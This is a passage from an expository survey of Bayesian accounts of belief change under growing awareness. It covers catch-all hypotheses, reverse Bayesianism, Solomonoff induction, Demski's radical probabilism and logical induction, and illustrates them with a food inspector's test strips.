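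One objection is that scientists may have found no alternatives because the problem is hard. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger include difficulty in their model, and it doesn't cancel the support, but it can leave very little. If scientists would find no alternative 95% of the time when few exist and 90% of the time when many do, the same search raises the credence only from 0.35 to about 0.357. Stanford's cases are reasons to think that this second set of figures is often nearer the truth, at least for fundamental theories. Using the argument to set the catch-all's credence is also somewhat circular, since it requires an initial opinion about how many unconceived alternatives there are. Dawid's remedy is to look at the research field's record. If theories that lacked rivals have tended to succeed there, that is a reason to expect few alternatives.

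Dawid and Wells (2024), in *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry*, apply a related idea to the hypothesis that every known particle has a heavier partner within reach of accelerators not much stronger than today's. Many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find these partners, but it has not. They set an agent's priors by the agent's optimism or pessimism about theory building, constrained by the field's past predictive success. They find that an optimist's credence should fall only moderately and remain substantial, while a strong pessimist's hardly changes. So the field's track record limits what a reasonable person can believe about unconfirmed theories, but people with different attitudes to theory building can still have very different credences.

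### De Canson's defence of the catch-all

Chloé de Canson (2024) thinks philosophers have given up on the ordinary catch-all too easily. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, she reconstructs the usual case against it: nobody knows its content, so nobody can tell how the evidence bears on it, so there is no principled way to give it a credence. She denies that the second step follows from the first. Suppose someone who has never heard of short stories receives a wrapped book and can think of only two kinds, novels and poetry. If the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient has a good reason to think the book is neither. Similarly, a physicist impressed by the number of abandoned theories in history may be justified in expecting today's theories to fail as well.

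She adds that many ordinary propositions are just as hard to assess. A person with no training in physics may understand "supersymmetry" and "quantum gravity" no better than "some other theory", and even experts can be unsure which of two well-understood theories the evidence favours. If Bayesians excluded propositions for being hard to assess, they would have to exclude much of what they want to model.

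These examples are counterexamples to the claim that catch-alls are always intractable. They are less effective against Salmon's objection, which was about likelihoods. A long record of failed theories may justify a high prior for "something else", but Brewster could not have used that record to work out how probable dark lines in the spectrum were if something else was true.

De Canson's other argument is that the probability axioms already require a catch-all, because anyone with a credence in a proposition must also have one in its negation. The recipient who has a credence in "novel or poetry" must therefore have one in "neither", whether or not a new idea ever comes along. "Neither" is an ordinary negation, like "it will not rain". Aronowitz calls the catch-all somewhat ad hoc, and it is on the usual view, in which Bayesians add it only to make room for future theories. When the recipient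 learns of short stories, "neither" splits into "short stories" and "something else still", just as "poetry" might split into verse and prose poems. De Canson concludes that all awareness growth consists in drawing finer distinctions within a space that was complete from the start, and that orthodox Bayesianism can represent it without amendment.

De Canson herself raises the strongest objection. A person might be convinced that novels and poetry are the only kinds of book there could be. This person considers "neither" impossible, so there is no catch-all to split. De Canson replies that such a person has mistaken a contingent claim for a necessary one. Orthodox Bayesianism already forbids such mistakes by demanding logical omniscience, so she sees this as an old problem for the theory rather than an additional one. Her reply fairly defends orthodoxy against the charge that new theories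 raise a special difficulty, but it keeps the unrealistic demand for logical omniscience that Garber wanted to drop.

The inspector's mistake was milder. She would have agreed, if asked, that test strips can be faulty, but her credences in the two kitchen hypotheses already summed to 1, so she had none left for any other explanation. De Canson can say that she should have reserved some credence. She would still have had to decide how much of it to give to contaminated strips, and de Canson leaves that question to whatever further norms govern awareness growth.

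## When a new possibility appears, should the odds between the old ones stay fixed?

When a new theory takes its credence from a catch-all, every older theory keeps exactly the credence it had. Reverse Bayesianism, a rule that the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø named and defended in 2013, requires only that the odds between the old possibilities stay the same. Their credences may all shrink in proportion to make room for the new one, so the rule needs no catch-all.

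Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, give the rule a general form. Let P be a person's credences before their awareness grows and P⁺ their credences afterwards. For any two incompatible old propositions A and B, each with a positive credence,

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B).

A and B must be basic claims, meaning that they contain no "not", "and" or "or". Otherwise the rule would also fix the ratio between the credences in A and not-A, and since these sum to 1, no old credence could ever change. The name comes from the fact that conditionalization reverses the step. If someone with the new credences learned that the truth was among the old possibilities, conditionalizing would take them back to P.

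### Where the rule comes from

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice, which Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) restate in *Reverse Bayesianism*. A person chooses between acts whose consequences depend on the state of the world. At every level of awareness, the person's preferences obey the standard axioms of expected utility theory. One further axiom, awareness consistency, connects the levels. If two acts that the person could already compare would have the same consequence as each other in each newly noticed state, the person's preference between them must stay the same.

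A pair of bets shows why this axiom fixes the odds. Suppose someone is indifferent between a bet that pays 1 unit of utility if A is true and a bet that pays 4 units if B is true. For an expected-utility maximizer, this means P(A) = 4 × P(B). They then notice a third possibility, in which both bets pay nothing. If they remain indifferent, P⁺(A) = 4 × P⁺(B), and the odds are still 4 to 1. The axiom assumes that the new idea doesn't favour A over B, an assumption that critics of the rule reject.

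Richard Bradley, in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), adopts the rule as a norm for real people, who have never thought of every possibility. He argues that a rational change of belief should be conservative, and that merely noticing a possibility is no reason to revise the relations between old beliefs. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, illustrates Bradley's account with tomorrow's weather. Someone who has considered only cloud, rain, snow and sun may think of mist. This is expansion, because mist is incompatible with everything on the old list. If they had a credence of 0.4 in cold rain and 0.1 in cold snow, both credences may fall, but cold rain must remain four times as likely as cold snow.

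Refinement divides the old possibilities more finely, as when the person realizes that any of these kinds of weather might be humid or not. The old list still covers everything, so Bradley holds that the old credences should not change. A credence of 0.2 in cold, cloudy weather stays at 0.2, and the person divides it between the humid and non-humid versions.

### How much credence does the newcomer get?

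Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine how much credence to give mist. A credence of 0.01 in mist would preserve the odds between rain and snow, and so would 0.9. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this.

Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, partly settle what reverse Bayesianism leaves open by assuming that the outcomes of different acts are statistically independent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person thinks one chemical is always safe and a second has a 20% chance of causing harm. They then discover that the first has a 10% chance of causing harm. Under reverse Bayesianism, the possibilities they already recognized now share 0.9, still divided 4 to 1, so "neither is harmful" gets 0.72 and "only the second is harmful" gets 0.18. Reverse Bayesianism alone does not determine how to divide the remaining 0.1, but adding independence gives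 0.08 to "only the first is harmful" and 0.02 to "both are harmful".

The assumption of independence is reasonable for some pairs of risks, such as groundwater contamination from fracking and explosions of imported liquefied gas. It fails for catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex, since both risks depend on how common the virus is. In such cases the person also needs to know how the risks are correlated. Even where independence holds, it doesn't determine the 10%. Chakravarty and colleagues simply assume that the person learns this figure when making the discovery.

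### The inspector's two sets of odds

Independence is a natural assumption for the food inspector, because the condition of her test strips has nothing to do with how the restaurant runs its kitchen. With the prior of 0.001 for contaminated strips, her credences after the five positive tests are as follows.

| | Sound strips | Contaminated strips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful kitchen | 0.00000004 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
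| Careless kitchen | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

If the strips are sound, the odds that the kitchen is careless rather than careful are still 3.2 million to 1, but the overall odds have fallen to about 1.3 to 1.

Whether she has obeyed reverse Bayesianism depends on which propositions count as the old ones. If they were "careful kitchen, sound strips" and "careless kitchen, sound strips", her idea is an expansion and she has followed the rule. If they were "careful kitchen" and "careless kitchen", it is a refinement and she has broken the rule. Yet keeping the overall odds at 3.2 million to 1 would be a mistake. To do so with a credence of 0.86 in contaminated strips, she would have to be almost certain that the kitchen was careless even if the strips were contaminated and the tests therefore worthless.

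Her earlier state of mind doesn't settle which description is correct. She took sound strips for granted, so she had no reason to distinguish a careless kitchen from a careless kitchen with sound strips. The timing of the idea also matters. If she had thought of contamination on her way to the restaurant, both sets of odds would have been 1:1 before and after the idea, and she would have obeyed the rule on either description. Ordinary conditionalization on the test results would then have made the two sets of odds differ.

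*Do You Know What I Mean?* (2025) treats matching old propositions to new ones as translation from a poorer language into a richer one. Its formal results cover awareness but not yet belief revision, so they don't determine which odds the inspector should preserve.

### A film, a tenant and a coin

Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule can fail even in a simple refinement, with no test results involved. In their example, someone wondering what film the local cinema is showing has considered only thrillers and comedies, in French or German. They then realise that the dialogue might be easy or hard to follow. They think the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so they expect easy dialogue, which they associate with thrillers, and they become more confident that the film is a thriller. Suppose, with invented figures, that they began at even odds between thriller and comedy and now think easy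 dialogue 80% likely. If a film with easy dialogue has a 60% chance of being a thriller and one with hard dialogue has a 30% chance, their credence in a thriller rises to 0.48 + 0.06 = 0.54.

A defender of the rule might reply that this person already knew about the owner and should have expected a thriller all along. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the person couldn't have made that inference without the idea of easy and hard dialogue. Another reply divides the episode into two steps. First the person's awareness grows without changing the odds, and then the person learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step artificial because nothing happens then that the person could learn from.

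They trace the failure to a difference between new ideas and new evidence. Someone who learns E becomes certain of E and leaves their credences conditional on E unchanged, which clearly separates what changes from what doesn't. A new idea alters how the old propositions relate to others. "Thriller" used to cover two possibilities, a French thriller and a German one, and now it covers four, so any credence about thrillers might reasonably change.

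Steele and Stefánsson still accept the rule where the new idea is evidentially irrelevant to the comparison between A and B. In the formal version that Mahtani discusses, this condition is met if the new possibilities exclude both A and B, or if supposing that one of the new possibilities is true leaves the odds between A and B unchanged. This gives the right result for the inspector. Contamination excludes both sound-strip hypotheses, so the odds between those two must stay fixed. But contamination is compatible with either kind of kitchen, and supposing it true makes the two kinds equally likely, so the rule doesn't require the overall odds between them to stay fixed.

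Mahtani objects that two cases can have the same formal structure and still need different answers. A guest in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord hears someone singing in the shower. The guest has credence 0.5 that the singer is the landlord and 0.5 that it is Bob, the only tenant the guest has thought of, and then realizes that there might be another tenant. It seems right for the guest to lower both credences equally, which raises the credence that the singer is a tenant above 0.5.

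Suppose someone about to see a fair coin tossed believes that the tails side always shows a lion, then learns that some coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads and tails should each stay at 0.5, and only the lion should lose credence. But Stonehenge excludes both heads and the lion, just as the other tenant excludes both the landlord and Bob, so the restricted rule keeps heads and the lion equally likely. If Stonehenge gets a credence of 0.2, heads falls to 0.4 and tails rises to 0.6, even though the person has learned only about the coin's design.

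No restriction based only on the structure of the earlier credences can get both cases right. Mahtani concludes that a description of the earlier state must also include people's attitudes to possibilities they have never consciously considered. A first-time visitor to what looks like communal housing would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, whereas an old friend of the household would be astonished, and some earlier difference between the two must explain this. The proposal is plausible for tenants, and perhaps for test strips. But Mahtani doesn't extend it to radically new concepts, and it is hard to see what attitude a physicist in 1850 could have had to general relativity.

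### Defending a restricted rule

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, answers Mahtani by distinguishing two steps, in which a person first revises their awareness and then extends their credences to the revised set of possibilities. Roussos argues that a rule such as reverse Bayesianism belongs to the second step, and that Mahtani's cases show that we need a theory of the first.

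This seems the most promising defence. The person watching the coin can work out that Stonehenge is another design for the same side, while the guest can work out that another tenant is an additional person who might be singing. They then know to preserve the odds of heads to tails for the coin, and of the landlord to Bob for the shower. But most of the reasoning now comes before the rule applies, and someone who makes a mistake there will preserve the wrong odds.

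Other defenders restrict the rule to allow for evidence that arrives with the new idea. In an example from Karni and colleagues, an injured athlete thinks a painkiller has an even chance of getting him back into competition next month. He then learns that the drug is highly addictive. This raises the possibility that he will never compete again, and it rules out competing next month if he takes the drug. Their generalized rule keeps the odds fixed only between old possibilities that the discovery has not ruled out.

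Piermont's *Unforeseen Evidence* (2021) proposes a rule in which a person first extends their old credences to the new possibilities and then conditionalizes. Suppose a patient has credence 1/2 in disease A and 1/4 in each of diseases B and C. A doctor explains that C has two variants, which the patient had never heard of, and that the test results exclude one of them. If the patient divides C's credence equally between the variants and then conditionalizes, the credences in A, B and C become 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The odds of A to B stay at 2:1, while the odds of A to C rise from 2:1 to 4:1. The rule is sensible for the patient, but it can't justify the inspector's change of mind about the kitchen, because she thought of contaminated strips without receiving any new evidence.

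### Do the arguments for conditionalization carry over?

Philosophers have defended conditionalization with several arguments that might also yield a rule for responding to new ideas. Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, tests whether six of them do.

Peter Brown argues that a plan to conditionalize on whatever a person learns has the highest expected practical benefit, judged by their present credences. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace make the same case for epistemic benefits such as accuracy. Nobody can consciously plan for a particular new idea, so Pettigrew treats a plan as a disposition, or as a device for judging a change of belief afterwards. But we still can't calculate the plan's expected benefit. In the ordinary case, each possible world determines what evidence the person will receive and so what the plan will lead them to believe.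 The old possibilities don't specify which ideas will occur to the person, so neither Brown's argument nor Greaves and Wallace's constrains how someone responds to a new idea.

David Lewis's argument concerns bets that guarantee a loss, and R. A. Briggs and Pettigrew have given a similar argument about accuracy. Applied to awareness growth, both arguments require a person's present credences to be a weighted average of the credences they might adopt later. This requirement rules out very few changes in credence. Suppose someone thinks their friend Jan is equally likely to be on the political left or right. They could plan to raise their credence in "right" to 7/12 if they learn to distinguish socialists from communists, and to lower it to 5/12 if they learn to distinguish social from fiscal conservatives. Neither change is justified, but they average to 1/2. Only one of them may actually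 happen, and a person can defend almost any change by pointing to an opposite one they would have made in other circumstances.

The remaining two arguments don't involve plans. Dmitri Gallow's version assumes that someone who learns E no longer cares how accurate their credences would be if E were false. If they use their old credences to calculate expected accuracy, counting only the cases where E is true, conditionalizing on E is the best response. The practical version replaces accuracy with the benefits of acting on one's credences. Noticing a finer distinction doesn't rule anything out, so in a refinement the same calculations favor keeping the old credences, as Bradley's rule requires. In an expansion, the old credences no longer cover all the possibilities, so the person can't use them to calculate expected accuracy or benefit, and the arguments again permit any response.

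Pettigrew rejects even the result for refinement as a general requirement. He assumes that several sets of credences can be rational given the same evidence. A person is then bound by their old credences only as long as they still see the world that way, and a new idea can change how they see it. Typically, they realize that if they had thought of the possibility at the outset, they would have started from different credences and would by now have reached different conclusions. The inspector is in this position. The effect is usually local. The thought that Jan might be a leftist could unsettle someone's beliefs about Jan's politics, but not about the number of white rhinos. New evidence can also make people abandon their old credences, but less often, because they have usually considered in advance that they might receive it. Pettigrew concludes that rationality constrains responses to new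 ideas much less than responses to new evidence.

Pettigrew's own counterexample to reverse Bayesianism is less persuasive than Mahtani's. In it, someone thinks Jan is equally likely to be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and then learns that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. Pettigrew thinks this person may reasonably give each of the four positions a credence of 1/4, which raises the credence that Jan is a liberal from 1/3 to 1/2. By the same reasoning, they could raise it further by learning of more liberal factions. Pettigrew replies that no level of political classification is privileged, but that seems a reason to distrust dividing credence equally rather than to do it again.

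### When a new idea displaces the prior

*Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper 2025) describes how a new idea can lead someone to drop their prior even though they apply reverse Bayesianism throughout. The person is slightly unsure which prior to use, so they assign probabilities to several and adopt the most probable one. If they give 90% to a prior on which a claim is as likely to be true as false, and 10% to one on which it is twice as likely to be true as false, they adopt even odds.

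The person then becomes aware of a distinction that divides each possibility in two. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine how to divide the credence, so a single prior can have many extensions. If the person considers ten extensions of the favoured prior equally probable, they share its 90%, or 9% each. If the person considers only one extension of the rival, it keeps the full 10% and becomes the most probable option. They adopt it, and the odds on the original claim move from even to 2 to 1.

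Schipper offers this as a generalization of reverse Bayesianism that may suit transformative ideas, though it can also serve as a criticism of the original rule. The result depends on adopting only the most probable prior. Someone who averaged over the priors would have a credence of about 0.52 in the claim both before and after the new idea. In the model, a person's confidence in a prior can collapse without new data, but the collapse depends on how many ways they can think of to extend each prior.

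### Preparing for unspecified ideas

People can also expect to have new ideas without knowing what the ideas will be. Maher (1995), in *Probabilities for new theories*, uses this to reply to the kind of pessimism Earman expressed. He argues that Bayesian theory can identify suitable methods for assigning credence to new theories, and that it allows the credences of existing theories to change as a result. His agent has placeholders for theories nobody has yet formulated, each with a positive credence. Steele and Stefánsson object that a fixed stock of placeholders limits what the agent can later discover.

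In a talk to the *Higher Seminar in the Philosophy of Science*, Stefánsson argued that rationality strictly constrains how people may expect to respond to new ideas but hardly constrains how they actually respond. The averaging requirement Pettigrew discusses has some force when applied to these expectations. If someone expects that every idea they might have will raise their credence in a claim, they should raise it now.

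*Unintended Consequences* (2026) presents an economic model of agents who choose actions knowing that they may have overlooked the true causal model of their situation. The prospect of an outcome they have never conceived attracts them only when the options they understand have a low expected payoff.

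## Does Abram Demski's radical probabilism solve the problem, for people or for AI agents?

A reasoner who had considered every hypothesis from the start would need no rule for new ones. Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, described such a reasoner mathematically in 1964. Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment and the theory of rational agents, thinks this approach evades the problem of new theories. He defends a looser account of rational belief, which he takes from Richard Jeffrey.

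### A list that already contains every theory

In Solomonoff induction, each hypothesis is a computer program that predicts a stream of observations. The list of hypotheses includes every such program, and the prior of a hypothesis H depends only on how briefly a program can express it:

P(H) = 2^(−K(H)),

where K(H) is the length in bits of the shortest program for H. Each extra bit halves the prior, so simple hypotheses start ahead, but no computable hypothesis starts at zero.

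Marcus Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, claims that this formally solves the problem. When somebody thinks of a new hypothesis, its length fixes its prior, whatever evidence they already have, and they then conditionalize on all of that evidence. The older hypotheses keep their priors, because the priors on the list may sum to less than 1, so adding a hypothesis doesn't require lowering the others. If a person who has considered only part of the list rescales their credences to sum to 1, adding a hypothesis shrinks all the older credences by the same factor, as reverse Bayesianism requires.

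The formula also penalizes theories built to fit the data. In *Problem of Old Evidence*, Demski imagines a Dr. Bad who competes with Einstein by publishing a list of all the observed orbits as a theory of gravity. The list fits perfectly, but it is very long, so its prior is low. Someone could also "predict" twenty past coin tosses by writing the results into a program. This adds about 20 bits to the program, which divides its prior by about a million. The program gives the results a probability of 1, compared with about one in a million for a fair coin, so the gain in likelihood cancels the loss in the prior.

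In principle, the food inspector now has the number she lacked. Five positive tests are 3,125 times as probable if her strips are contaminated as they are if the kitchen is careless. Contamination is therefore the more probable explanation if its shortest description is at most 11 bits longer than the careless kitchen's, and the less probable one if it is 12 or more bits longer. But these lengths depend on the programming language, and changing the language can alter them by far more than one bit. Hutter lists this among the theory's drawbacks. He suggests measuring length relative to everything scientists already know, which would make the choice of language matter less, but the inspector couldn't realistically write all of that down.

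She couldn't calculate the lengths anyway. A search may find shorter and shorter programs for a hypothesis, but no general method can prove that the shortest one found is the shortest there is. Hutter accepts this and treats the theory as a gold standard for practical methods to approximate. *Don't choose theories* (2017) defends the same ideal by arguing that the order in which people invent theories shouldn't affect what they end up believing, but concedes that nobody knows how to estimate the error of a reasoner who uses only part of the list. Hutter wrote in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) that the arguments had probably not yet convinced the scientific world.

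Demski argues that a finite reasoner considers only a few hypotheses at a time, forming new ones and discarding old ones, and that there should be principles for doing this well. He says that treating every hypothesis as present from the beginning is "dodging the question". He also doubts that cheating can always be detected from a program's length. A program presented as a new insight into the prime numbers might secretly contain a standard method for calculating them and still be short, because the primes have a short definition.

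### Changing one's mind without new evidence

Jeffrey called his view radical probabilism, and Demski set out a version of it in 2020. Demski's version still requires a person's credences at any one time to obey the probability axioms. It drops the assumptions that people learn by becoming certain of some proposition and that their credences conditional on that proposition stay fixed (rigidity). It also drops the demand that every rational change of belief be a Bayesian update.

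In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey describes someone about to hear a recording of Shakespeare. The listener knows that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud and thinks the two about equally likely. After hearing the voice, the listener is 90% sure it is Gielgud. Something in the sound justified the change, but the listener couldn't put it into a sentence, so there is no proposition to conditionalize on.

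The listener can still use this change to update other credences. Suppose, with invented figures, that the listener thinks the reader is 90% likely to have loved the actress Vivien Leigh if he is Olivier and 10% likely if he is Gielgud. Hearing the voice doesn't change either figure, so the credence that the reader loved her falls from 0.5 to (0.1 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.18. Philosophers call this update Jeffrey conditionalization. It requires rigidity, which means that conditional probabilities like these two stay the same, and Jeffrey thought it correct only under that condition.

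Demski is more interested in cases where rigidity fails. His example is seeing a convincing proof that P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. He wouldn't know in advance what to think and would have to consider it carefully. People are often in the same position when they meet a new theory.

The usual defence of conditionalization is a Dutch book argument, which shows that anyone who breaks the rule will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in E and 0.6 in H given E, but plans to adopt a credence of 0.4 in H on learning E. A bookie sells the agent two bets:

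- For 60 cents, a bet that pays $1 if H is true, with a refund if E is false.
- For 10 cents, a bet that pays 20 cents if E is true.

The agent considers both prices fair. If E is false, the agent gets the refund and loses 10 cents on the second bet. If E is true, the agent now values the first bet at only 40 cents and sells it back at that price. The agent loses 20 cents on the first bet and gains 10 on the second, so it loses 10 cents overall whether or not E is true.

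To arrange this, the bookie must know the agent's plan. If the agent were going to adopt a credence of 0.8 instead, the bookie would need to buy the first bet rather than sell it. Demski concludes that the argument applies only to agents who know how they will update. A bookie who predicted the agent's reaction better than the agent did would still make money, but losing to a better-informed bettor doesn't make the agent irrational. The inspector had no plan for the idea of contaminated strips, so the argument doesn't apply to her. Pettigrew reached a similar conclusion about other arguments concerning plans.

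Some constraints remain, including the averaging requirement that Pettigrew discusses, which rules out any drift in credence that the agent can foresee. Credences must also eventually settle. If the inspector's credence in a claim swung between 0.4 and 0.6 forever, a bookie could keep buying a $1 bet from her for 40 cents and selling it back for 60. This argument is weaker than an ordinary Dutch book, because a bookie who can't foresee the next swing may end up holding a losing bet. Demski acknowledges this and notes that there are other proofs of convergence.

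### A coin outside the hypothesis space

Conditionalization can itself violate the requirement that credences settle down. In Demski's example, an agent watches a long series of tosses of a fair coin. It considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 1/3 and that it is 2/3, and starts with a credence of 1/2 in each. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each tail halves them, so the agent's credences depend only on how far heads are ahead of tails.

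| Heads minus tails | Credence that the chance of heads is 2/3 |
|---|---|
| −5 | 0.03 |
| −1 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.999 |

With a fair coin, the difference wanders at random and returns to zero infinitely often. Each time, the next toss moves the credence from 1/2 to either 1/3 or 2/3, so it never settles. The swings also grow. After 10,000 tosses, a difference of 100 in either direction is unremarkable and gives odds of about 10³⁰ to 1 in favour of one of the two false hypotheses.

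An orthodox Bayesian can reply that the agent should have included the hypothesis that the coin is fair. But even an agent with a hypothesis for every fixed bias would have the same trouble if the coin landed heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, and so on. The Bayesian can add a hypothesis for that pattern too, but only after thinking of it. Demski's agent would instead notice that its confidence keeps collapsing, and would hold both credences near 1/2.

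This gives heads on the next toss a probability of (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3) = 1/2, which is correct even though the agent has never thought of a fair coin. But the advantage is limited. For heads on both of the next two tosses, the same credences give (1/2 × 1/9) + (1/2 × 4/9), or about 0.28, when the right answer is 0.25. The agent can't get both forecasts right without a new hypothesis.

Demski also thinks a model can lose credence without any rival gaining it, because the evidence fits worse than expected. The inspector might reasonably have reacted to her five positives this way before she thought of the strips. But her credences must still sum to 1. At a talk Demski gave in 2020, the host described moving the credence to "I do not have a good hypothesis here yet", and Demski asked how that could work if this hypothesis makes no predictions. Salmon had raised the same difficulty about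 the catch-all.

A reader of Demski's work suggested a "Socratic" hypothesis that gives every possible observation the same small probability, even if these probabilities don't sum to 1. This supplies the likelihood that the catch-all lacked. But the inspector's conclusion about the kitchen would depend heavily on that probability, and she would still need a reason to choose one value over another.

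### How far this helps the inspector

Demski's motive was logical uncertainty, not Earman's problem, and he says he can't imagine being very interested in radical probabilism for any other reason. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows, such as a distant digit of π. People can reduce it by thinking for longer, without observing anything new. The motive therefore suits Earman's milder cases, where more thought could have uncovered the new theory.

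The more radical cases are harder, because Demski's rules still don't allow a credence to rise from zero. If general relativity was outside a physicist's possibility space in 1850, or had zero credence, no permitted change could give it a positive credence.

For theories that already have some credence, the rules permit almost any change. Once the inspector thinks of contaminated strips, she may give that explanation a credence of 0.86, 0.38 or 0.01. Demski points out that any change that keeps zero credences at zero is equivalent to a Bayesian update on suitable "virtual evidence", a made-up observation with whatever likelihoods the change requires. But she would have to know what new credences she wanted before she could work out those likelihoods.

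Demski distinguishes good changes in belief from bad ones. Agents can trust the results of their own further reasoning without trusting whatever they would believe after taking a psychedelic pill. He admits that this distinction doesn't follow from the axioms, and that people have no exact description of what counts as reasoning well by their own standards. For people, then, radical probabilism mainly removes the objection that it is irrational to change a credence without new data. The inspector may give up her near-certainty about the kitchen, but the theory gives no method for deciding how much to lower it.

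### A market of theories

Logical induction gives a more definite account of where changes of belief come from. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that sets credences in the sentences of a formal language as market prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a credence of 0.5. Programs called traders buy and sell shares while a slow deductive process proves theorems one by one. The algorithm must set prices that no efficient trader can exploit. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay limited.

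In such a market, a price of zero can rise again. Suppose the price of a sentence that nobody can disprove keeps sinking. A trader with $1 can spend 50 cents on a share when the price falls below 1/2, 25 cents on another when it falls below 1/4, and so on. It never spends more than its dollar, but its possible winnings have no limit, so the price can't go on sinking to zero. Garrabrant and colleagues add that the market may occasionally jump to unwarranted certainty, but always corrects the mistake. This is more than Demski's general rules allow, though it applies only to sentences the formal language can already express.

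New theories enter this market as new traders, added one after another from an endless list. A newcomer makes money by moving prices in the right direction before other traders do. It can't make any from old evidence, because the price of a known fact is already $1. A trader that traded on general relativity in 1915 would have earned nothing from Mercury's orbit and would have had to wait for something like the 1919 eclipse.

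The inspector could run a similar market on her test results. If nearly all the money backed the careless kitchen hypothesis, a share in "the sixth dish tests positive" would cost about 20 cents. A trader betting on contaminated strips would buy, and would make 80 cents a share if the test came out positive. It would earn nothing from the five positives she already has, although they are what made her suspicious. Demski sees good reasons to ignore old evidence, especially when it has biased the search for a hypothesis. But he doesn't think support from old evidence should be ruled out altogether, and he says he is still a bit puzzled. Logical induction also offers her little practical help. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

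In *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024), Richard Ngo criticizes assigning credences to true-or-false propositions. In a sequel, *Towards a formal scientific epistemology*, he treats logical induction as a major step towards a formal theory of science. Logical induction's traders resemble scientific theories in ways that Bayesian hypotheses don't. They can bet on a few questions and ignore the rest, and they needn't exclude one another.

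Ngo wants old evidence to count for something, but for much less than a successful prediction, since a theory's inventor may have designed it to fit that evidence. But a trader's bets affect prices, so crediting a newcomer with past successes might mean rerunning the whole market from the beginning. He also suggests letting traders give money to or invest in one another, so that a corrected version of a theory could inherit most of the credit the original had earned.

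Inheritance is a promising answer to Earman's question of where a new theory's credence should come from, because it takes that credence from the theory's ancestors. Ngo doesn't say how much to take from them. He also warns that wealth is a poor measure of truth. If a mostly true theory's wealth is divided among many slightly different versions of it, each version is about as true as the original but has much less wealth.

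A commenter on Ngo's post objects that the algorithm's starting budgets are arbitrary, because any way of dividing the money among the traders satisfies the criterion. Because the money is limited and the list of traders is endless, later traders must also start with less and less, like the late theories in Earman's complaint about shaving off. A late trader can catch up by winning bets, but only on evidence that has yet to come in.

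### Agents smaller than their world

The usual guarantees that a Bayesian agent will learn well depend on realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses with positive prior credence. Demski and Scott Garrabrant question this assumption in their work on embedded agency, which concerns agents that are part of the world they reason about. To satisfy realizability, such an agent would have to hold within itself a model of the whole world, including itself. The same difficulty arises on a small scale when two agents play rock-paper-scissors, since neither can have a perfect model of the other if an agent that anticipates its opponent's prediction can make a different move.

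Hutter proves that Solomonoff induction's total prediction error is never much worse than that of any computable rival in a large class, even when the true process isn't computable. But no real AI agent can run Solomonoff induction. An agent with a shorter list of hypotheses may, like the agent with the coin, become almost certain of something false.

Demski's remedy is to require good behaviour that doesn't depend on realizability. For example, credences should converge and be well calibrated, so that claims with a credence of 0.8 turn out true about 80% of the time. He also thinks virtual evidence could be useful in training AI systems. A programmer could directly adjust an agent's credence in any proposition, including propositions about how to reason, without presenting the correction as something the agent observed. This could make an agent take a neglected hypothesis more seriously,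 but only if the agent can already represent it.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's infra-Bayesianism relaxes realizability in another way. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across the set. Even without a prior for contamination, an AI inspector that left the reliability of its strips open might retest with a fresh box, which is sensible whether or not the first box was contaminated. A broad enough set may also cover explanations that nobody has thought of, but it doesn't single out any of them for testing.

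The commenter on Ngo's post prefers a different design, the bounded rational inductive agent, in which hypotheses bid against one another for control of the agent's decisions. When a hypothesis runs out of money, it drops out and the agent stops devoting computation to it. This rule for discarding old hypotheses is half of what Demski asked for, but the replacements still come from a list that somebody specified in advance.
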